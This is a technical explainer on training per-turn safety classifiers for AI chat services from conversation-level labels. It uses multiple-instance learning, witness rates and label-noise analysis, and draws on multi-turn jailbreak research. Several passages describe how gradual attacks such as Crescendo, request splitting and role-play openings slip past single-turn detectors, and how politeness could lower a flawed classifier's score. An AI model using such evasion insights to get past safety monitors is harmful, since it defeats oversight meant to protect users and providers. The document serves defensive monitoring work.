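# Training per-turn safety classifiers from conversation-level labels

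## What the labels cover and what the classifier must predict

A per-turn safety classifier reads a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and scores how likely each message is to be harmful. Companies that run large language models can use these scores to cut off dangerous answers and find passages for human review. A turn is one message from either the user or the assistant. An exchange is a user's message and the assistant's response to it.

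Safety teams usually don't have a harmful-or-harmless label for every turn, which would make training the classifier an ordinary supervised learning problem. They tend to have one label for each whole conversation, or know only that the company banned an account. The difficulty is getting reasonably trustworthy scores for single turns from these coarse labels.

### Where the coarse labels come from

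Much of the coarseness comes from how companies review and punish misuse. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI says that when users may be planning to harm others, it routes their conversations to a small team that knows the usage policies and can ban accounts. In a letter to a Canadian minister about the shooter's account, OpenAI wrote that an automated system detected the account, human reviewers considered whether its owner had broken the usage policies, and the company banned it in June 2025. Such a process produces a decision about an account. The reviewer may know which message led to the decision, but the training data won't include that information unless the review tool has a field for it.

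Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions "account-level actions" as a means of enforcement. A company may ban an account for breaking its rules on supported regions rather than for harmful text, so an account label is weaker evidence about any one turn than a conversation label.

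Synthetic training data have a similar structure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to catch jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent. Each exchange in the training data has one binary label that covers the whole exchange. These labels are easy to produce, because whoever asks a model to write a harmful exchange already knows what they asked for. Finding the sentence where the text becomes harmful is extra work.

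Annotators could go back and label each turn, but people in other fields often don't do the equivalent work. Cheplygina, Tax and Loog (2014), in *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets*, give two reasons. Detailed labels are more expensive: a radiologist can tag a whole scan far more quickly than each pixel of it. The boundary may also be hard to draw at all. An engineer knows that a hard drive failed but cannot easily say which stretch of its measurements was the failure. Both reasons apply to conversations. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, make the argument about tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. They call token labels prohibitively expensive, and also subjective because the harm in a token often depends on distant context. They add that every change of safety policy requires a new round of annotation. A conversation has far fewer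 turns than tokens, so expense is a weaker objection to labelling turns, but labelling each turn of a ten-turn conversation still takes ten judgements instead of one.

Some finely labelled data exist. *Kelp* (2025), which presents another monitor for text during generation, cites FineHarm, a set of 29,000 prompt-response pairs with token-level annotations. However, several models generated those responses, so a team monitoring its own model may find that its harmful outputs look different.

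Data sets also differ in what a positive conversation label means, as Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. In some, the label marks an attempt, so malicious intent by the user at any point is enough, while in others it marks a success, so the assistant must have produced disallowed content. A team looking for the harmful turn will therefore search the user's messages in the first case and the assistant's in the second.

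### Why a monitor needs scores below the level of the conversation

The most pressing reason to assess a response before it is complete is that users of a chat service read it as the model writes it. Many safety classifiers examine only complete responses, so by the time they raise an alarm, the user already has the text, as Fang and colleagues observe. To prevent harm, a monitor has to work with the text written so far. *PGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the model's internal state at each token and assesses everything up to and including that token. What happens after a flag depends on the application, which can report it, interrupt the response or change how the model continues.

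The part of a conversation seen up to a given point is its prefix. Hu and colleagues write the prefix up to turn $t$ as $\mathcal{C}_{\le t}$ and define an optional running score on it,

$$p_t = \Pr(y = 1 \mid \mathcal{C}_{\le t}),$$

where $y$ is the conversation label, with 1 for harmful. The monitor raises an alert at the first turn where $p_t$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Of two monitors with equal accuracy, the better one reaches the threshold earlier on the harmful conversations.

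The value $p_t$ is a forecast of the label for the whole conversation, not a score for turn $t$. It can rise before anything harmful has appeared, if the opening resembles the start of a known attack, and it won't necessarily fall after the harmful turn. It may be good enough for stopping a conversation, but it isn't good enough for identifying which message was the problem.

Reviewers need to know which turns are harmful. A reviewer given only a score of 0.97 for a long conversation has to read all of it, but one who sees a high score on the sixth turn can start there and read the surrounding turns. This also matters for appeals, because when a ban is based on something the user wrote, whoever decides the appeal has to find the passage. Anthropic counted 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026.

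Turn scores also limit how much harmless material is blocked by mistake. Cunningham and colleagues note that in a system that scores text during generation, a single flag blocks all later content. A false alarm on the second turn therefore blocks the rest of the conversation too. Services seem to tolerate very few false alarms. In December 2025, Anthropic ran its classifier on live traffic without letting it act on its flags, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, including both correct and mistaken flags.

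### Multiple-instance learning and its vocabulary

Training from labels on groups is an old problem in machine learning, usually called multiple-instance learning (MIL). The name goes back to drug design. *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) addressed the problem of predicting which molecules would bind to a target. A molecule can take many shapes, one of which may do the binding, but the available measurement covers only the molecule as a whole. Dietterich and colleagues found that, in predicting musk odour, algorithms that ignored this ambiguity did very poorly and an algorithm that tried to identify the responsible shapes did best.

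Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) already used the terms that researchers use now. The labelled group is a bag and its unlabelled members are instances. For the present problem the bag is usually a conversation and the instances are its turns, although in the Anthropic work the bag is one exchange and the instances are tokens. The standard MIL assumption holds that a bag is positive exactly when at least one of its instances is positive. With $y_t$ for the unseen label of turn $t$ in a conversation of $T$ turns, this is

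$$y = \max(y_1, \dots, y_T).$$

Under this rule, a harmless label is much more informative than a harmful one. It means that every turn in the conversation is harmless, whereas a harmful label doesn't identify which turns are harmful or how many there are. Other rules are possible, such as counting a conversation as harmful only when several turns together add up to harm.

In their survey *Multiple Instance Learning*, Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) call the positive instances in a positive bag its witnesses. The witness rate here is the share of turns in harmful-labelled conversations that are themselves harmful. The simplest way to train a turn classifier is to copy each conversation's label to all its turns, and the accuracy of these inherited labels depends on the witness rate. They are nearly all correct if nearly all turns in the harmful conversations are harmful, but if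 few are, most of the labels marked harmful are wrong.

The alternative is to have the classifier score each turn, combine the scores with a pooling function, and compare only the combined score with the conversation label. Suppose that in a ten-turn conversation, one turn scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0.05 each. Taking the maximum gives the conversation a score of 0.9, while taking the mean gives it 0.135 because the nine low scores pull the average down. Maximum-style pooling is common in safety work. For example, *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) tests a detector that scores each turn separately and flags the conversation if any turn is flagged, alongside a version that reads the whole conversation at once.

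Either a separate text classifier or an activation probe can do the scoring. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes to predict the next token. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is linear, meaning it multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds a constant and converts the result to a probability. Because the model already computes the activations, running the probe adds almost no computation.

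Unlike a molecule's shapes, the turns of a conversation come in order. Carbonneau and colleagues note that most MIL methods assume, often without stating it, that instances are drawn independently. Turns violate this assumption because each one responds to the last, and an attacker may build up to a request over several messages. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that harmful and harmless conversations become easier to tell apart in a model's activations as an attack proceeds, so the same label probably fits the late turns of an attack better than the early ones.

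### A running example

A dataset might contain 1,000 conversations labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled harmless, each with 10 turns. If the harmful conversations average one harmful turn each and the harmless ones have none, then 1,000 of the 20,000 turns are harmful, or 5%. The witness rate, which is the proportion of harmful turns within the harmful-labelled conversations, is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 0.1.

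If the standard MIL assumption holds without exception, every harmful conversation has at least one harmful turn, so an average of one harmful turn per harmful conversation means that each has exactly one. If the assumption fails for some conversations, because a reviewer made a mistake or because the harm comes from the sequence of messages rather than any single one, those conversations have no harmful turn and others must have two or more. The training set is split evenly between harmful and harmless conversations for convenience, but real traffic is overwhelmingly harmless.

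Now take one of the harmful conversations and let its sixth turn be the harmful one. Three different targets for the classifier come apart:

| Target | Turns 1–5 | Turn 6 | Turns 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited label | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Harm somewhere in the prefix | harmless | harmful | harmful |
| The turn's own label | harmless | harmful | harmless |

The team has the inherited labels. A monitor that ends conversations could use the prefix target, and a reviewer wants the turn's own label.

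A classifier can do well on conversations and badly on turns. Suppose the attackers in this data set all open with the same kind of role-play set-up, which is harmless in itself, and the classifier learns to flag only that opening turn. With the maximum as pooling function, it classifies all 2,000 conversations correctly, but it misses all 1,000 harmful turns and flags 1,000 harmless ones. Its accuracy on turns is 90%, compared with 95% for a classifier that never flags anything. This example is invented, but Carbonneau and colleagues warn that when a negative instance often appears together with a positive one, an algorithm is liable to mistake the negative instance for a positive one.

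For the same reason, published figures need careful interpretation. Hu and colleagues report an F1 score (a combined measure of how many harmful items a classifier catches and how many of its flags are right) of 0.9394 on 14,038 conversations. Their network also has an output for single turns, but they gave it zero weight in training, so the score applies only to conversations, and the accuracy on single turns is unknown.

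A team that wants each turn's own label must therefore first assume how harmful turns produce a harmful conversation, because the choice of training method depends on that assumption. It then trains the classifier on the coarse labels and uses its annotation budget on the turns where a label would help most. Before anyone relies on the scores, the team checks them against an audit set, a sample of turns labelled by hand. It sets thresholds last, because it can't choose them sensibly until it knows how often the classifier errs on turns and how those errors add up over a conversation.

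## Deciding what makes a turn harmful

In the running example, the sixth turn was the harmful one by definition. In practice, someone has to read the conversation and decide, and the answer depends on what they count as harmful. A turn can be harmful when read alone. It can also be harmful given what came before it, even if the same words would be innocent elsewhere. Or the reader may look for the completing turn, where the conversation as a whole first contains enough to enable harm.

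### Three readings of one conversation

Suppose a provider's policy forbids helping anyone to track down a person who wants to be left alone.

| Turn | What happens | Harmful alone | Harmful given what came before | Completing turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks which running clubs a town has | | | |
| 2 | The assistant lists three | | | |
| 3 | The user writes that a former colleague, who has told him to stay away, runs with the club that trains on Tuesdays, and that he means to confront her | yes | yes | |
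| 4 | The assistant advises him to leave her alone | | | |
| 5 | The user asks which of the three clubs trains on Tuesdays | | yes | |
| 6 | The assistant names the club | | yes | |
| 7 | The user asks where and when that club meets | | yes | |
| 8 | The assistant gives the place and the time | | yes | yes |

An annotator who reads each turn in isolation marks one of the eight as harmful, while one who reads them in order marks five, because the purpose of the later questions is clear after turn 3. A team therefore has to decide whether to judge turns in isolation or in context before it can estimate its witness rate, the fraction of turns in a harmful conversation that are themselves harmful.

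The target also determines what input the classifier needs. Turn 5 is a question that any runner new to the town might ask. A text classifier that receives only that turn can't tell the two people apart, so if the training labels mark turn 5 as harmful, it learns to flag runners who ask the same question. It needs the earlier turns as well to learn harm in context. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks, creates one example per user turn, containing everything up to and including that turn. An activation probe has an advantage here, since a model's activations on turn 5 already depend on the earlier turns.

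In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), a language model scored each pair of user message and chatbot reply without the rest of the conversation. On average, these scores agreed closely with scores for whole conversations. The paper acknowledges, however, that isolated scores can't capture how earlier context changes the meaning of an exchange, and that rescoring every turn with its history would take many more long calls to the judging model. Agreement between averages is also weak evidence that the model scored the right turns as harmful, because a conversation can have the right average even when the high score is on the wrong turn.

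The completing turn matters most for a monitor that has to stop an answer in time. TurnGate, a defence trained on labels for the first harmful turn, has a target close to this. *THRD* (2026) is more gradual. When the risk looks uncertain, or late in a conversation, its evaluator judges a response after the user has received it, and the system uses that verdict to decide how to handle the next turn. The reasoning is that one partly helpful response is rarely a complete violation but is a sign that the conversation is moving towards harm. In the example above, such a system could flag turn 6 and refuse at turn 8.

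Whether a completing turn exists depends on what the assistant did. If it had refused at turns 6 and 8, a data set that labels attempts would still count the conversation as harmful because of turn 3, while one that labels successes would count it as harmless. Merging the two kinds of data set can therefore put near-identical refused conversations in opposite classes.

Hu and colleagues' training data follow the success definition, under which a conversation is a jailbreak if any assistant turn contains harmful content that the user elicited through manipulation. In use, however, their classifier doesn't receive the final assistant turn. It would have to score the running-club conversation after turn 7, before the place and time appear, so its score is partly a prediction of what the assistant will do.

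### From turn labels to a conversation label

We write $y_t$ for the label of turn $t$ under the team's chosen target. Cheplygina and colleagues point out that learning to label instances from labelled bags requires an assumption about how instance labels relate to bag labels. Four such assumptions are plausible for conversations.

**At least one harmful turn.** The standard MIL assumption is a logical OR over the turns, which can also be written as a count:

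$$y = 1 \iff \sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t \ge 1.$$

Some harmful conversations contain only one harmful turn, as when a user spends nine turns on holiday plans and one asking for a threatening letter. Hu and colleagues built 903 conversations roughly like this by inserting one adversarial turn late in an otherwise harmless dialogue. These make up under 2% of the 48,339 jailbreaks in the training set, although proportions in a curated set are weak evidence of those in real traffic.

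The assumption can fail in either direction. A conversation labelled harmful may have no turn that a reader can identify as harmful, and one labelled harmless may contain a harmful turn. The second failure is easy to overlook because teams often use ordinary chat logs as their harmless class. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, used 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, as harmless examples. A manual check found jailbreak templates and role-play safety tests among them.

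The same data can also satisfy the assumption that a harmful conversation has at least one harmful turn under one target and violate it under another. Over half of Hu and colleagues' jailbreaks present a request as part of respectable work, such as journalism or historical research, and each turn may look benign in isolation. The assumption fails on many of these conversations if turns are read alone, but it can still hold if they are read in context, since the label required harmful content in some assistant turn.

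**At least $k$ harmful turns.** Here the label depends on a count:

$$y = 1 \iff \sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t \ge k.$$

Carbonneau and colleagues use traffic as an example of a label that requires several positive instances. Each car on a road is a positive instance, but it takes many cars to make a traffic jam. A harassment policy that requires action only at the third insult has the same form, with a threshold of $k = 3$.

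The drawback is that a harmless label no longer means every turn is harmless. With $k = 3$, each of the 1,000 harmless-labelled conversations in the running example could contain two insults, so up to 2,000 of their 10,000 turns could be harmful. To check the assumption, an annotator can count harmful turns in a sample of conversations from both classes. The share of conversations labelled harmful should jump at $k$ harmful turns. If it rises gradually, reviewers probably weren't applying a fixed count.

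**A known share of harmful turns.** If a fraction $\pi$ of the turns in each harmful-labelled conversation is harmful, then for those conversations

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t = \pi T.$$

In the running example $\pi = 0.1$, so each ten-turn conversation has one harmful turn. Cheplygina and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a provider can estimate what proportion of a person's mail is spam and use that to classify individual emails. They note that an exact fraction is a stronger assumption than "more than none", so learning should be easier when it holds. A team might set the fraction itself when generating synthetic conversations, or estimate it from hand-labelled ones. A pooling function can then use the fraction in training.

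A looser version requires only that the two classes differ in their percentage of positive instances. *Multiple Instance Learning for ECG Risk Stratification* (2018) relies on this version to predict patients' outcomes from heart recordings. Under it, harmless conversations may contain some harmful turns, but a lower percentage than harmful conversations do.

Some methods take the witness rate, here the share of harmful turns in a conversation, as a parameter. Carbonneau and colleagues mention as a drawback that these methods assume the same rate in every bag, which here means every conversation. They are therefore a poor fit when the share varies between conversations. For example, an average rate of 0.1 could come from ten-turn conversations with one harmful turn each, or from ten-turn conversations of which half have two harmful turns and half have none. A method that expects exactly one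 harmful turn per conversation will be wrong about every conversation in the second set.

**A property of the whole.** Sometimes the conversation is harmful and no turn is:

$$y = F(x_1, \dots, x_T), \quad \text{where } y = 1 \text{ is possible with } y_1 = \dots = y_T = 0,$$

and $x_t$ is the text of turn $t$. A user might collect facts about a private person over many messages, each of them trivial, until the answers together form a profile that would let a stranger find her. Carbonneau and colleagues take a similar case from image recognition. A picture of a beach needs both sand and water, but sand alone suggests a desert and water alone the sea, so neither patch is a "beach patch".

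Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give this kind of harm a formal definition. A conversation qualifies if it meets three conditions: it violates the policy overall, every exchange scores below a threshold $\tau$ when a scorer $g$ sees it alone, and some scorer $G$ with access to the history reaches its own threshold $\theta$:

$$y = 1, \qquad \max_i g(t_i) < \tau, \qquad \max_i G(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) \ge \theta.$$

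Here $t_i$ is an exchange. The paper lists five ways such harm can build up: splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, wearing down the assistant's refusals, collecting scattered facts, drifting from one purpose to another, and planting misleading instructions early in the conversation.

The definition's dependence on $g$ is a weakness for anyone who wants turn labels, because a poor scorer makes more conversations count as this kind of harm. If $g$ misses an openly threatening message, the conversation meets the second condition even though a person would point to the message at once. The category of planted instructions is also doubtful, because many readers would call the planting itself a harmful turn. Mishra and colleagues treat their list as a starting point and leave to later work whether annotators can apply it reliably. In practice, if a careful reader can name the harmful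 turn, that is a sign that "property of the whole" is the wrong assumption.

Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a data set of 1,800 conversations, every harmful conversation had three user turns and every harmless one had only one. A program that counts turns can therefore classify the data set perfectly. To avoid this, they wrote 1,200 conversations of equal length, in which harmful conversations are paired with harmless ones on the same topic.

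Another test used 972 human-written conversations, each with three user turns. Two safety classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, reached AUCs of 0.695 and 0.997 on it. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. It seems that at least some models can catch gradual escalation just by reading the full transcript. However, the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so part of the success may come from recognising the source.

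If no turn is harmful under any of the readings, there are no turn labels for a training method to recover. Carbonneau and colleagues say more generally that methods that have to find positive instances are unsuitable when instances have no clear class. The team can still classify the whole conversation or ask annotators to mark the turn that completes the harm.

Choosing an assumption also doesn't guarantee that the trained model satisfies it. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built synthetic data with two signals: an easy one that violates the assumption and a slightly harder one that is consistent with it. They changed the easy signal in the test data. A model fails if it does better than guessing in training but worse than guessing in the test, which shows that it learned the wrong signal. Five of the most prominent neural network designs for MIL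 failed at least one such test. An older design that scores instances separately and takes the maximum passed the test for the "at least one" assumption. The failing models could learn to treat the absence of something as evidence for a positive label. In a safety classifier, that might mean scoring a conversation as harmful because nobody said thank you, and an attacker could lower the score by being polite.

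### Whole conversations against single turns

If every harmful conversation contained at least one turn that was harmful when read alone, a good single-turn detector would need no history. It could score each turn and flag the conversation when any score was high enough. Two studies from 2026 tested this approach and got opposite results.

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* tested it on 2,400 conversations from three data sets of multi-turn attacks and harmless dialogues. The paper's detector, BAGEL, averages the scores of up to nine small classifiers, each trained on a different set of single prompts. The researchers ran BAGEL and three existing detectors on the conversations. Each cell below gives the figure for reading the whole conversation, then the figure for scoring turn by turn. All rates are shares of conversations.

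| Detector | F1 | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, 1 classifier | 0.636 / 0.625 | 0.593 / 0.862 | 0.59 / 0.51 |
| BAGEL, 5 classifiers | 0.660 / 0.648 | 0.748 / 0.894 | 0.57 / 0.53 |
| BAGEL, 9 classifiers | 0.704 / 0.664 | 0.508 / 0.597 | 0.67 / 0.61 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 0.192 / 0.375 | 0.062 / 0.239 | 0.53 / 0.53 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.258 / 0.312 | 0.100 / 0.196 | 0.53 / 0.51 |
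| ToxicDetector | 0.647 / not run | 0.067 / not run | 0.72 / not run |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful conversations a detector catches and the share of harmless ones it lets pass. It can be calculated from the study's error rates, and random guessing gives 0.5.

On this data, F1 is a poor guide to whether a detector works better on whole conversations or single turns. BAGEL has a higher F1 on whole conversations, and OpenAI's moderation API and ShieldGemma have a higher F1 on single turns. The published rates imply that about 48% of the conversations are harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would score about 0.65, more than BAGEL with one classifier. The moderation API nearly doubles its F1 when it works turn by turn, but it flags 17.7 percentage points more of both the harmful and the harmless conversations, so it is no better at telling them apart.

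Every detector that the researchers tested on both whole conversations and single turns had a higher false positive rate when it scored turn by turn. This would be expected from an any-turn rule, because each extra turn is another chance for a false alarm. It doesn't show that the harm in these conversations is spread over several turns. The researchers didn't report a separate threshold for each way of reading, and BAGEL's thresholds came from single prompts. BAGEL could also read only 512 tokens at once, so it saw only a truncated version of longer conversations. None of the detectors were trained on multi-turn conversations from this set. The evaluation also had no turn labels, so nobody can say whether a flagged turn was the harmful one.

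Sheta and colleagues avoid the threshold problem by comparing AUC, which covers every possible threshold. They adapted GradSafe, a detector for single prompts. It pairs a prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure", computes how training on that reply would change the model's parameters, and measures how closely this change resembles the one that known unsafe prompts produce. Sheta and colleagues applied GradSafe to windows of one or more consecutive user turns and gave each conversation its highest window score. Alternatively, they joined all user turns together and scored the combined text.

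Single turns gave the highest AUC on 537 jailbreaks written by people, with the WildChat conversations as the harmless class and Llama 3.1 8B as the model. The AUC was 0.810 for one turn, 0.761 for windows of three turns and 0.738 for the full history. Single turns beat the full history even in conversations with seven or more user turns. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless turns in the window pull the measurement away from the unsafe direction. They add that a high score on one turn doesn't mean the turn contains the whole harmful aim.

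On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the order reversed, with the full history scoring 0.591 and single turns 0.561, both close to guessing. Short windows therefore did better only for one detector on one model, which doesn't establish where harm occurs in conversations.

The most informative result is for Crescendo, an automated attack that begins with innocent questions and escalates slowly. On 149 successful Crescendo attacks against Llama, single-turn scoring fell to an AUC of 0.502. Windows of three fell to 0.305, so successful attacks usually scored lower than ordinary chats. The user turns were politely and neutrally worded, and the unsafe content typically appeared in the assistant's responses, which the detector never read. Combining a success label with a classifier for user turns therefore breaks the "at least one" assumption, because although the conversation may well contain a harmful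 turn, the classifier doesn't score it.

The choice of harmless conversations mattered at least as much as the window. Windows of three reached an AUC of 0.984 against 183 synthetic harmless chats, and the best threshold flagged 8.7% of those chats. The same threshold flagged 90.9% of the WildChat conversations. The manual check showed that some of these weren't harmless, but that is unlikely to explain such a high figure.

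Hu and colleagues tested a classifier trained on whole conversations. When they replaced the part of the network that relates turns to one another with a plain average over turns, it caught 75.6% of jailbreaks instead of 92.1%, and wrongly flagged 4.6% of safe conversations instead of 2.8%. This may be because the relations between turns carry information that no single turn has. But the full network can also give one turn most of the weight, which an average can't do. The same gap would therefore appear if most jailbreaks had one decisive turn.

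### Reading fifty conversations

Detector scores don't settle which assumption fits, so the team has to read conversations. A day of reading is usually enough to rule out a bad choice. The team draws 50 harmful-labelled conversations at random and mixes in 50 harmless-labelled ones. It doesn't tell the reader which is which, because a reader who knows that a conversation is harmful will tend to find a turn to blame. The reader first sees the turns singly and out of order, then each conversation from beginning to end. For each conversation, the reader records whether some turn justifies a harmful label by itself, whether one does so only in context, how many such turns there are, and whether the user or the assistant wrote them.

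If nearly all the conversations labelled harmful contain a turn that justifies the label by itself, and those labelled harmless don't, it is reasonable to assume that a conversation is harmful if at least one turn is, and the classifier can read single turns. If the turn is recognisably harmful only in context, the assumption may still hold, but the classifier also needs the preceding turns. If conversations labelled harmless also contain one or two harmful turns, that suggests requiring at least $k$ harmful turns. Assuming a known share of harmful turns is worth considering only if that share hardly varies between conversations. If a reader repeatedly finds no harmful turn in conversations labelled harmful, the harm is a property of the whole conversation.

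Fifty conversations give only a rough estimate. If 45 have a turn that justifies the harmful label, the true proportion could plausibly be between 78% and 97%. At 78%, 220 of the 1,000 harmful-labelled conversations in the running example would have no harmful turn, and training on the assumption that each has at least one would raise the score of some harmless turn in each of those 220. Recording every conversation's policy area and source helps show whether these exceptions cluster. If they do, say in one data set or among privacy cases, the team can exclude that group from turn-level training and use it only for a classifier of whole conversations.

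## Giving every turn its conversation's label

With inherited labels, a team can train any text classifier or activation probe as if someone had labelled the turns by hand. In the running example, 10,000 turns are labelled harmless, all correctly, and 10,000 are labelled harmful, though 9,000 of those are harmless.

A classifier trained on labels this bad can still rank turns well. If harmless turns look the same in both kinds of conversation, the 9,000 wrong labels don't teach the classifier to score one harmless turn above another, and harm is the only consistent difference it can learn. In real conversations, harmless turns often differ between the two kinds, and the classifier then learns those differences.

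### What the classifier learns

For any text a turn might contain, let $r$ be its probability among harmful turns divided by its probability among harmless ones. A thank-you might have $r = 0.5$ and a request for a threatening letter $r = 100$. Let $w$ be the witness rate and $p$ the share of training turns that come from conversations labelled harmful.

A turn drawn from a harmful-labelled conversation is harmful with probability $w$ and harmless with probability $1-w$. The text is therefore $wr + 1 - w$ times as common there as in harmless-labelled conversations, where every turn is harmless. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a turn with this text carries a harmful inherited label is

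$$s = \frac{p(wr + 1 - w)}{p(wr + 1 - w) + 1 - p}.$$

A flexible classifier trained with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy approaches this value as the data grow. Since $s$ rises with $r$ whenever $w$ is above zero, sorting turns by the learned score gives the same order as sorting by $r$.

With $p = 0.5$ and $w = 0.1$, the formula becomes $s = (0.1r + 0.9)/(0.1r + 1.9)$.

| $r$ | Learned score | True probability that the turn is harmful |
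|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 19 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The scores are in the right order but far too high. Even text that never occurs in a harmful turn scores 0.47, because 9,000 of the 19,000 harmless turns come from conversations labelled harmful.

A team that flags every turn scoring above 0.5, a common default, therefore flags every turn with $r$ above 1. There are 19 harmless turns for each harmful one, so $r$ must exceed 19, a learned score of 0.74, before a turn is more likely to be harmful than harmless.

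The choice of cut greatly affects the number of errors. If a classifier had an AUC of 0.98 on turns, and $\ln r$ were normally distributed with equal variance for harmful and harmless turns, a cut at 0.5 would catch 933 of the 1,000 harmful turns but also flag 1,269 harmless ones. That is more errors than it would make by never flagging anything. A cut at 0.74 would catch 698 harmful turns and flag 124 harmless ones. Harmful turns are much rarer in live traffic, so the cut there has to be higher still.

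Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, analyse a more general version of this problem, in which each labelled class contains a fixed share of the other. They prove that cutting at the share of positive labels, here 0.5, minimises the balanced error, which is one minus the balanced accuracy. So the default cut suits someone who cares equally about the share of harmful turns missed and the share of harmless turns flagged, but not a reviewer who has to read the flags.

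Their result for AUC matters more in day-to-day work, because it determines what a team sees when it tests the classifier on inherited labels. In the notation used here,

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{inherited}} = w \cdot \text{AUC}_{\text{true}} + \frac{1-w}{2}.$$

At a witness rate of 0.1, a classifier that ranks every harmful turn above every harmless one has a measured AUC of only 0.55 on inherited labels, and someone who didn't know this would probably discard it. The formula also means that a difference of 0.01 in the measured AUC corresponds to 0.1 in the true AUC. With 10,000 turns of each label, the sampling error in the measured AUC is about 0.004 if the turns are independent, so the true AUC is uncertain by about 0.04. The uncertainty is larger in practice because turns in the same conversation resemble each other.

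Menon and colleagues also tested ranking under noise by randomly flipping labels in standard data sets. In a spam email data set, flipping 20% of the positive labels and 40% of the negative ones raised the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 2.5% to 4.9%. The increase was larger on smaller data sets and at higher noise. Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than with clean labels by a factor of $1/w$, or 10 in the running example, so low witness rates require more data.

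The next table shows how quickly results improve as the witness rate rises, with $p$ still at 0.5. The last column relates to the problem of topics, discussed later. It shows how many times more common a harmless topic must be among the harmless turns of harmful-labelled conversations than among those of harmless-labelled ones before turns on that topic cross the correct cut.

| Witness rate | Wrong labels among turns marked harmful | Score of a plainly harmless turn | Correct cut | AUC of a perfect ranking on inherited labels | Topic ratio that causes false flags |
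|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 12 |

At a witness rate of 0.9, as might occur if a user sends insults throughout a conversation, inherited labels are close to ordinary labels and the default cutoff is nearly right.

### The two conditions behind the formula

The derivation assumed that harmless turns look alike in harmful-labelled and harmless-labelled conversations, and that harmless-labelled conversations contain no harmful turns. The ranking does not need the second assumption. If a share $w_0$ of the turns in harmless-labelled conversations is harmful, the learned score still rises with $r$ as long as $w$ is greater than $w_0$. If the two shares are equal, the labels contain no information about harm, and if $w_0$ is greater, the ranking reverses.

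Under the harassment policy that takes effect at the third insult, each ten-turn harmful conversation might contain three insults and each harmless one two, so that $w = 0.3$ and $w_0 = 0.2$. Harmful turns still rank higher than harmless ones, but all scores lie between 0.47 and 0.60, so small estimation errors can change the order.

The label noise in the running example is one-sided, because every harmful turn has the correct label while 47% of harmless turns have the wrong one. *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Blum and Kalai, 1998) shows that learning from bags reduces to learning under one-sided random noise. A method that can handle such noise can therefore learn to classify instances from bag labels.

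Their proof assumes that all instances in all bags are independent draws from one distribution. Each conversation would then be a set of turns picked at random from a common pool. The first condition would hold, because a harmless turn would have no connection to the turns around it. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, call the independence assumption "very limiting" and irrelevant to many applications. They also show that if every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, every bag is positive, so no method can use the labels to tell the two types apart. A team whose only data is banned conversations has the same problem.

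Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, replace independence with a much weaker requirement, that each harmless instance appear in negative bags at least some fraction $\gamma$ of the time. In their example, a system learns to recognise spoons from labelled photographs. If every photograph of a spoon also shows a fork, and forks never appear elsewhere, the system can't learn which object the label refers to. A few photographs of forks without spoons would be enough to separate the two. They prove that, under this requirement, an ordinary classifier trained on inherited labels can learn to rank instances well.

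Some data sets label a conversation harmful when the user asks for harmful help, even if the assistant refuses. In these data sets, the assistant refuses in many of the harmful conversations and hardly ever in the harmless ones. When every turn gets its conversation's label, the classifier learns that "I can't help with that" is a sign of harm, and it gives a high score to what may be the safest turn in the conversation.

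### Topic, style, source and length

A classifier has no way of knowing that the team wants it to detect harm. It learns whatever separates turns with one label from turns with the other. Let $g$ be how many times commoner a text is among the harmless turns of harmful-labelled conversations than among those of harmless-labelled ones. The first condition says that $g = 1$ for every text. Without it, the odds of a harmful inherited label are

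$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\bigl[\,wr + (1-w)\,g\,\bigr].$$

At a witness rate of 0.1, $g$ has nine times the weight of $r$.

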